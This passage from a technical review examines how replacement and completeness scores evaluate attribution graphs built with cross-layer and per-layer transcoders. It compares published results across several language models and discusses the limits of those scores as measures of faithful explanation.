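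The averages in the plot are therefore better evidence that CLTs score higher. Ameisen and colleagues conclude from them that moving from PLTs to CLTs brought the biggest methodological improvement. However, some of the CLT's advantage could come from its size. The two dictionaries have the same number of features, but the CLT has about five times as many parameters. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, and a CLT feature writes to nine of them on average. Including its encoder vector, a CLT feature has an average of ten vectors, while a PLT feature has two.

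Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two types when trained with the same amount of compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

### The effect of dictionary size

On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features. Larger dictionaries scored higher, with large but diminishing returns. L0 stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so the larger ones didn't score higher just because more features were active. But Ameisen and colleagues also trained the larger dictionaries for longer, so the results don't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

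Zhuo and colleagues isolated the effect of dictionary size, although they measured reconstruction error rather than graph scores. They trained every CLT on the same data, with an average of ten active features per layer, and varied the dictionary from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. The fraction of variance unexplained was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, if the trend continued that far.

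Activating more features had an even weaker effect. With 32,768 features per layer, the error was proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer, so doubling $k$ cuts the error by about 9%.

Larger models also seem harder to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an L0 of 235. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%, almost twice that of the 10-million-feature CLT on the 18-layer model. The team measured graph scores on the 18-layer model, so the Haiku graphs in the companion paper may score lower.

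### How researchers choose the prompts

Many tokens are easy to predict from grammar or by copying an earlier word. A random sample would contain many of them, so the average score would mostly reflect how the model writes "the" or repeats a name. Ameisen and colleagues therefore evaluated their graphs on what they call random but nontrivial tokens, taken from short passages of the Pile, a public collection of training text, excluding its books.

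Zhuo and colleagues follow the same approach and state their rules exactly. They keep a prompt only if it meets four conditions:

- The model's most likely next token is the one that actually follows in the text.
- That token makes up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text.
- It doesn't appear earlier in the prompt.
- The model's cross-entropy on it is above 0.2, which means a probability below about 82%.

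The evaluation prompts that Ameisen and colleagues list include "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled", and one ending with "work in her lab over the", where the next word is "summer". Both are specific words that the model predicted correctly, but with less than full confidence.

The rule against repeated tokens probably has a large effect on the scores. If a word has already appeared, attention can copy it to the output, which gives its embedding a direct edge to the logit. This edge raises the replacement score even though it doesn't pass through any feature.

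The filter also limits the averages to short prompts with correct answers, so they are weak evidence about graphs for a model's mistakes or for long conversations. Because the filter depends on the model's own predictions, it selects different prompts for different models. For example, Qwen3-8B may predict a token correctly with 60% confidence while GPT-2 gets it wrong. Two studies can therefore follow the same rules and still test their dictionaries on different text.

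Scores also depend on the source of the text, because dictionaries tend to do better on text that resembles their training data. Zhuo and colleagues draw their prompts from held-out text with the same mix as the CLTs' training data, which combines ordinary pretraining text, written-out reasoning and instruction examples in a ratio of 5:2:1.

### GPT-2 and Llama: scores at different levels of sparsity

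A dictionary with more active features usually has a higher replacement score, but its graphs are larger and harder to read. A single score therefore doesn't show whether one type of dictionary is better than another. For their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues trained each type on GPT-2 Small at several levels of sparsity and plotted the replacement score against the number of active features (L0). One type is better if it scores higher at the same L0.

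They also gave the dictionaries roughly equal numbers of parameters, unlike in the comparison on the 18-layer model. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of 6.5 decoder vectors. The CLTs therefore had about 246,000 vectors per layer and the PLTs had about 262,000.

Lindsey and colleagues used GPT-2's end-of-text marker as the extra token in front of each prompt to keep the model's unusually large first-token activations out of the scores. Otherwise, even a small relative error on the first token would produce a large error vector, which attention could carry to later positions. The marker doesn't affect GPT-2's prediction loss.

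The dictionaries differed in their activation function, which decides which features are active:

- **ReLU** sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which each feature learns in training.
- **TopK** keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets all others to zero.

Researchers choose the L0 of a TopK dictionary before training. With ReLU and JumpReLU, a training penalty reduces the number of active features, and researchers can measure the resulting L0 only after training.

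CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs at the same L0, at least up to a few hundred active features per token. JumpReLU CLTs scored highest, slightly ahead of ReLU CLTs. Among PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK scored about the same. Lindsey and colleagues call the PLTs' scores worse but not dramatically worse. This suggests that the large gap on the patent office prompt, 0.61 for CLTs against 0.37 for PLTs, overstates what CLTs gain when both types have the same number of parameters. The two comparisons also used different models, so parameter count may not be the only reason the gaps differ.

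"Incremental" CLTs save memory by sharing decoder vectors. Each feature has one decoder vector per writing layer, rather than one for every pair of reading and writing layers, and its activity in a layer is the sum of what its encoders detected in that layer and all earlier ones. Incremental CLTs scored about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, so sharing the vectors seems to lose most of the CLT's advantage.

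In an appendix, Lindsey and colleagues repeat the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs again scored higher than PLTs, and the three activation functions did about equally well. In both models, lower reconstruction error went with a higher replacement score among transcoders of the same architecture, but the relationship differed between architectures. For example, PLTs with skip connections scored lower than ordinary PLTs with the same error.

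*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also reports replacement scores at matched L0, using 30 prompts with rare, non-repeated and correctly predicted target tokens. It includes transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. With 10 to 100 active features, these scored higher than a baseline of the model's strongest neurons. TopK transcoders didn't beat the baseline, so whether a transcoder improves on neurons depends on how it was trained, even at the same L0.

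### Four CLTs on Qwen3-8B

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues published the most detailed comparison with exact values. They trained four CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer and trained on 3.2 billion tokens. They scored all four on the same 100 prompts.

| CLT | L0 | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
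| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Per-Layer TopK activates the ten strongest features in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues propose, activates the 360 strongest from all layers combined, so it can use more of them where reconstruction is difficult. It activates 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, but on average fewer than one in the last layer.

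Cross-Layer BatchTopK also pools the budget over all tokens in a training batch. When researchers apply the CLT to a single prompt, there is no such batch, so they must estimate each feature's activation threshold from the training data. These thresholds turned out too high, so only 289 features are active on average.

The JumpReLU CLT had a target L0 of 360 but only got down to 452, because the penalty Zhuo and colleagues used shrinks as L0 approaches the target and became too weak to switch off more features. By the end of training, 41.2% of this CLT's features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions.

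This result is compatible with JumpReLU's success on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues used a different penalty and warn that JumpReLU needs careful tuning. Zhuo and colleagues also found it sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Their comparison may therefore show that JumpReLU is hard to train well, rather than that it is worse when trained well.

JumpReLU has the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features. They didn't test this by training a JumpReLU CLT with an L0 of 360, but the other results allow a rough estimate. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has 71 fewer active features than Cross-Layer TopK, and its replacement score is 0.039 lower. At that rate, JumpReLU's score would fall from 0.589 to about 0.54 with 360 active features, making it the lowest. The real drop might be smaller, because Cross-Layer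 BatchTopK's high thresholds mainly suppress rare features, which may be especially informative.

L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has fewer active features than Per-Layer TopK and a larger reconstruction error, yet its replacement score is practically the same. Like JumpReLU, it can concentrate features in the middle layers. The table's reconstruction error is an average that weights all 36 layers equally, whereas the replacement score weights errors by their influence on the output. If errors in the middle layers have more influence than errors elsewhere, dictionaries that favour those layers would score better than their average error suggests. The published averages can't separate this effect from that of L0.

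Completeness varies by only 0.013 across the four CLTs, compared with 0.040 for replacement, mainly because the paths are about four edges long.

Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between prompts, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. If individual replacement scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of 0.01. Using the same prompts for every CLT makes the comparison more precise, since a difficult prompt probably lowers all four scores. The difference of 0.001 between Cross-Layer BatchTopK and Per-Layer TopK is still too small to rank one above the other.

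### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparison in these studies is between Cross-Layer TopK and Per-Layer TopK on Qwen3-8B. The two CLTs have the same size, L0 and training data, and Zhuo and colleagues scored them on the same prompts with the same code. The CLTs differ only in how they distribute active features among the layers, which very likely explains the 0.040 gain in replacement score.

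Cross-Layer TopK does better than JumpReLU on both measures, with a higher score and fewer active features. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also has fewer active features than JumpReLU but a lower score, so the table doesn't show which of the two would do better at equal L0.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Three of them report both a reconstruction error and a replacement score for CLTs:

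| Source | Layers in the model | Reconstruction error | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18 | About 11.5% | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cross-Layer TopK | 36 | 27% | 0.617 |
| Draye and colleagues | 12 and 16 | About 20–30% | About 0.8 |

The CLT with the smallest error has the lowest score, but it should have one of the highest if the scores were comparable. Zhuo and colleagues and Draye and colleagues report similar errors, yet their scores differ by almost 0.2.

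Depth could account for some of that difference, because paths through a deeper model can be longer, but the prompts may account for more. Draye and colleagues don't describe the prompts they used for their overall scores, but their example graph is for "The opposite of 'large' is", which is shorter and simpler than most of the Pile passages. They also don't give an L0 for these scores or say whether they pruned the graphs. They say their results reproduce those of existing CLTs. Without these details, a score of 0.8 isn't evidence that their CLTs explain more than the others.

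Reported L0 values can be hard to compare because some cover all layers and others cover only one. For a CLT, L0 usually counts the active features across all layers. An L0 of 88 in the 18-layer model is about five features per MLP layer, while 360 in Qwen3-8B is ten. Researchers often train a PLT separately for each layer and may report L0 for a single layer. An L0 of 64 per layer in a 36-layer model would add up to 2,304 active features per token.

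Pruning thresholds also vary, so it is safer to compare scores computed before pruning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the edges that account for 95% of the edge effect on the output, while Ameisen and colleagues use a 98% threshold.

The scores are not meaningful for graphs without error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to trace how Gemma-3-4b-it processes images and text. It lists token embeddings, active features and output logits as the graph's nodes, but no error nodes. Both scores would therefore be 1.0 however badly the transcoders reconstruct the MLPs.

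Differences in code affect the two scores unequally. Draye and colleagues compute their graphs with circuit-tracer, which may include embedding and error nodes in its completeness average. If it does, their completeness score of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.93 under the original definition, while their replacement score stays the same. The choice of output tokens affects both scores.

The first token could also account for some differences between scores. Zhuo and colleagues left tokens with extremely large activations out of the CLTs' training data, and nearly all of these were first tokens. They don't say whether their graphs include the first token of each prompt. If the graphs do include it, the CLTs have to reconstruct a kind of activation that was excluded from their training data, and the resulting errors could lower all four scores. This wouldn't necessarily change their ranking, but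 it could make the scores look worse than those for GPT-2, where Lindsey and colleagues corrected for the problem.

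## Does a higher score mean a better explanation of the model?

A high score doesn't guarantee that an attribution graph shows how the original model computed its answer, because the graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output by different steps. Researchers test this by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

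### Ablation tests of influence

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on 20 prompts. In one experiment, they removed (ablated) each feature in turn and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. They then compared three predictors of this change: the feature's influence on the output, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence was the best predictor and activation the worst.

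In another experiment, they ablated each feature and recorded the activations of later features. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the later feature's activation. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order. In the three graphs they plot, few pairs of features have a large influence but a small effect, or the reverse.

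Some of this agreement is nearly automatic because edges are linear. If attention patterns stay frozen during the experiment, removing feature A almost has to change feature B as the edge between them predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the predicted indirect effects are right, such as the effect on a feature C that B activates. The 0.72 figure covers both direct and indirect effects.

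The experiments support the use of influence, but they don't test the scores. Both scores add up influences, so the influences need to be right in size as well as in order. If the true effects were proportional to the square of influence, the Spearman correlation would be 1, but the sums would give weak sources too much weight. The experiments also removed only features, while the scores compare features with error nodes.

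Ameisen and colleagues also didn't compare high-scoring graphs with low-scoring ones, so their results don't show whether a graph with a replacement score of 0.8 predicts the effects of interventions better than one with a score of 0.4. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* likewise treats the accuracy of individual edges, which interventions test, as a separate question from the scores.

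### Larger dictionaries score higher but respond less faithfully

Another experiment by Ameisen and colleagues comes closer to testing the scores. They made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement model, for example by altering one feature, and compared the responses in later layers. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

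Larger dictionaries had higher replacement and completeness scores but did a little worse on this measure of faithfulness. They were slightly worse on the direction of the response and worse on its size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization in the local replacement model distorts the size of the response. If so, the results for direction, which were only slightly worse, are the better guide.

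Neither score can detect such a discrepancy, because both describe the prompt without any intervention, when the two models agree exactly.

### Skip connections and fine-tuning

The replacement score can also rank dictionaries differently from other measures of quality. Lindsey and colleagues tested PLTs with skip connections, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2 Small, these PLTs had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones at the same L0, but their replacement scores were no better, and were generally lower except in very sparse dictionaries.

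Lindsey and colleagues think the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. Anything these connections reproduce correctly, including those errors, lowers the reconstruction error, but the replacement score counts only the part that came from features or embeddings.

For example, suppose an MLP layer contributes 10 to a later node. With an ordinary transcoder, features supply 7 and the error node supplies 3. With a skip connection, features supply 5, the connection supplies 4 and the error node supplies 1. But if half of the connection's contribution comes from earlier error nodes, errors still account for 1 + 2 = 3. The reconstruction has improved, but no more of the input is interpretable, so the replacement score is the better guide here.

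The result depends on the model and the architecture. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave PLTs a net advantage. On GPT-2, incremental CLTs with a skip connection did about as well as full CLTs with the same number of parameters. In these cases, the better reconstruction presumably outweighed the errors the connections passed on.

Lindsey and colleagues also fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 PLTs with skip connections. They ran all the transcoders at once in place of the MLPs, without error nodes, and trained them to bring the output closer to the original model's while still reconstructing each layer. They hoped this would preserve more of the structure that matters for the computation and make error nodes less important.

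| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original output | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The output improved a good deal, but the replacement score fell slightly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the training may have put too little weight on reconstruction, or that a different form of end-to-end training would work better.

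Another possible reason is that the transcoders receive different inputs under the two measures. Without error nodes, errors compound from layer to layer, and fine-tuning can train later transcoders to compensate. Attribution graphs don't have this distortion, so the same adjustment could be useless or harmful there.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't pursue fine-tuning further because the score had fallen. But someone who wants transcoders that can stand in for the MLPs by themselves might well prefer the fine-tuned version. Ameisen and colleagues are more cautious about using the scores to make such decisions. They have found the scores useful for tracking improvements in dictionary training and for flagging prompts on which the method does poorly, but they don't regard them as fundamental quantities to optimize.

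### Neurons can score perfectly

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats the replacement score and reconstruction error as one kind of measure, and tests that run a sparse substitute in place of the original MLPs as another. In its experiments, which units do better depends on the kind of measure.

The study's alternative to a transcoder is the MLP itself, reduced to its most active neurons at each token. On Gemma 3 4B, the reduced MLP changed the model's output a lot, and its fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. With a linear map trained to correct its output, the reduced MLP matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was still much higher than theirs. The same pattern appeared in other models.

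Adding more terms to the correction lowered the reconstruction error without bringing the predictions any closer to the original model's. According to the study, this is evidence that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

However, the comparison probably overstates the neurons' advantage. Their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, the same measure on which they beat the transcoders, but the transcoders had no such training. This training can make a large difference, since fine-tuning cut the transcoders' divergence by 39% in the GPT-2 experiment.

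At practical levels of sparsity, the Gemma Scope transcoders have higher replacement scores than neurons, but a graph that includes every neuron gets a perfect score of 1.0. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, such a graph could have about 348,000 neuron nodes for every token, far too many for anyone to read.

The individual neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret, but their weaker ones mix more unrelated uses. The study also looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, it chose the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

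A graph with a lower score can still be useful. In the study, researchers built a graph from neurons to find out why Gemma 3 27B shows signs of distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. From this graph, a language model picked out 41 neurons that seemed related to emotion. The researchers then reversed and amplified these neurons' outputs. The share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66% to 31%, while results on two general benchmarks stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of this success came from the graph and how much from the language model's selection.

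### Not all features match the MLP equally well

The replacement score treats all features alike, but some seem to describe the MLP's computation much better than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they output. The paper calls these neuron features.

To see which features matter, the study compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output changes when a given input changes slightly. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with only the neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 with only the other features. The other features therefore help reproduce the MLP's output on a given input, but capture little of how that output would change if the input were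 different.

These other features also depend more on chance. In most of the study's settings, when the same transcoder was trained twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Replacement scores for transcoders with the same restriction would show how much of the score depends on what the features learn.

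The study also reports replacement scores for graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders, which have about the same width and L0 per layer in each model. The last column gives neuron features as a share of all features in the last third of the layers, after pruning to 100 features per token.

| Model | Layers | Median replacement score | Neuron features in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 0.62 | 46% |
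| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 0.49 | 70% |

As the models get larger, the score falls and the share of neuron features rises. This doesn't show that neuron features lower the score, because the larger models are also deeper, and depth alone may lower it. But ranking these dictionaries by replacement score would still put the one with the fewest neuron features first.

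A feature that matches no single neuron isn't necessarily an artefact, because the model may spread a concept over many neurons. The features for two-word phrases, for example, match no single neuron, but it is unclear from the study how far the original model represents such concepts.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A CLT can produce a graph that scores high but leaves out steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a toy model whose workings are known because its weights were set by hand.

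The toy model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, and it does this in two steps:

1. Four neurons in the first MLP layer detect the differences. One computes $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, which is 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and 0 otherwise. The other three cover the opposite case and the same two cases for $c$ and $d$.
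2. One neuron in the second layer adds up these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its result is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the output of each layer perfectly. The PLTs learned the two steps, and their second-layer features took the first layer's results as input. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT activated no second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of the original inputs and wrote the outputs of both layers directly, like a lookup table.

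Lange and colleagues don't calculate replacement or completeness scores, but both would be 1.0 for the CLT and for the PLTs, because reconstruction is perfect and all the error nodes would be zero. Only an intervention distinguishes the CLT from the PLTs. Setting the four intermediate values to zero stops the toy model from producing a 1, but the CLT's graph predicts no change because nothing in it depends on those values.

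In a real model, skipping steps can raise the replacement score. Suppose the model takes four steps, and 10% of the input at each step comes from error nodes. A graph with all four steps has a replacement score of $0.9^4$, or 0.66. If the CLT skips two steps and the error share at the other two stays the same, the replacement score rises to $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Completeness is 0.90 in both cases. The replacement score rises by the same amount whether the CLT has removed two redundant copies of a signal or two real steps in the computation.

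### Why training may favour shortcuts

Training penalizes a CLT for having many active features, but adding decoder vectors to an already active feature increases the penalty only slightly. Lange and colleagues argue that training therefore favors CLTs in which early features produce outputs that would otherwise come from later features.

With TopK, extra decoder vectors are not penalized, because TopK limits only the number of active features. With JumpReLU, the usual penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows more slowly than the sum of their lengths. Nine vectors of length 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total of 9. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on each feature also levels off as this length grows, so further vectors can add even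 less to the penalty.

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in real models. On GPT-2 Small, they trained a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. On Gemma-2-2B, they measured how much of the positive edge weight in attribution graphs came from each layer's features. Nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers when they used PLTs.

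But a legitimate CLT would also shift weight towards early layers, because it collapses repeated signals into single early features. The Gemma comparison also used public dictionaries from different sources, so the CLT and PLTs may differ in more than architecture.

Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on Qwen3-8B. Their Cross-Layer TopK activates more features in the early layers than those layers' reconstruction errors would suggest, including 13.8 in layer 3. They consider this consistent with Lange and colleagues' argument. But it activates the most features in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest, while the CLT in the GPT-2 experiment concentrated its features in the first layer.

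### Two explanations of the same prediction

The strongest evidence from a real model comes from Lange and colleagues, who built a CLT graph and a PLT graph for the same Gemma-2-2B prediction and got two different explanations. The model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence.

In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they produce "sell", which suggests that the model combines general grammar with a memorized correction. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to individual tokens or are active almost everywhere, which makes the computation look like pure memorization.

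Lange and colleagues tested the PLTs' present-tense features on new text. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

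This is good evidence that the features affect the model's choice of verb form, and therefore that the CLT graph leaves out something relevant. It is weaker evidence about CLTs in general. One reader commented that this particular CLT may have missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective makes CLTs more likely to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the PLTs could be adding steps that the model doesn't take.

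Other readers questioned how much the shortcut matters and what causes it. One cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. An author liked the idea but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input.

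Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalize the length of each layer's decoder vector separately. Another reader had already tried this in CLTs for Qwen 3, and it made little difference to how active features were distributed among the layers. The form of the penalty may therefore be only a small part of the cause.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. The study suggests that cross-layer connections may be unfaithful, but the same result would appear if the model really does compute a concept across several layers. Both CLTs had a median replacement score of 0.66, the highest of the nine dictionaries for which the study reports scores.

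The CLTs' large lead in replacement score doesn't correspond to a similar lead in the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues. The direction of the response was about as accurate with CLTs as with PLTs. The PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the change, but their errors then grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. These results don't show that CLTs are less faithful overall.

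### What frozen attention hides

Both scores also leave out why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B.

The attribution graph traces the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", and to the token "B" itself. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features direct attention to the right option. The graph treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it misses this step.

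Such a graph could still score well, because the direct path from the token "B" to the answer counts in full towards the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues don't report scores for this graph. The problem is more extreme in some small research models that have attention layers but no MLPs. Transcoders have nothing to replace in these models, so the graphs have no error nodes, and both scores are 1.0 on every prompt.

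These models can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and attending to the token that followed it. The graph would show only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". Haiku's graph for the same prompt has the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues say they have found many cases where missing attention makes their graphs essentially useless.

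Inactive features can cause a similar gap. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If they are completely suppressed, they are inactive and don't appear in the graph. Their inactivity may be an important part of the explanation, but it doesn't affect either score.

### Scoring graphs that include attention

Newer methods add attention to the graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include a separate type of node for attention. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed these graphs and calls the underlying models Complete Replacement Models.

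The original scores can't be applied unchanged to graphs that replace attention layers with interpretable nodes. With frozen attention, moving information between tokens adds no error, but if the new nodes reproduce attention imperfectly, the missing part has to go into additional error nodes. Suppose that, with attention frozen, an output gets 6 from an embedding through attention, 3 from features that trace back entirely to the prompt, and 1 from an error node. The replacement score is 0.90. If attention nodes reproduce only 80% of the contribution of 6, another 1.2 becomes error and the score falls to 0.78, even though the new graph explains more of the model.

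Explaining the attention pattern itself needs a different calculation, because attention depends on two positions at once. The model compares a vector at the position that is looking for information (the query) with a vector at the position that might supply it (the key). Each vector is a sum of readable parts $f$ and errors $e$, so the comparison splits into four terms:

$$(f_q + e_q)^\top W (f_k + e_k) = f_q^\top W f_k + f_q^\top W e_k + e_q^\top W f_k + e_q^\top W e_k$$

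where $W$ is a fixed matrix and $q$ and $k$ stand for query and key. Only the first term is fully readable. If errors make up 10% of each side and nothing cancels, that term accounts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total. The replacement score has no place for this figure, since it treats the finished attention pattern as a constant.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead measures how many parts of the attention mechanism one has to examine. It compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to use sparse attention. Accounting for 90% of the attribution that passes between features through attention takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions in the sparse version, and 3.4 times fewer attention heads (the units that each compute one attention pattern). This makes the graph simpler to read, but it can still leave unexplained why those heads attend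 where they do.
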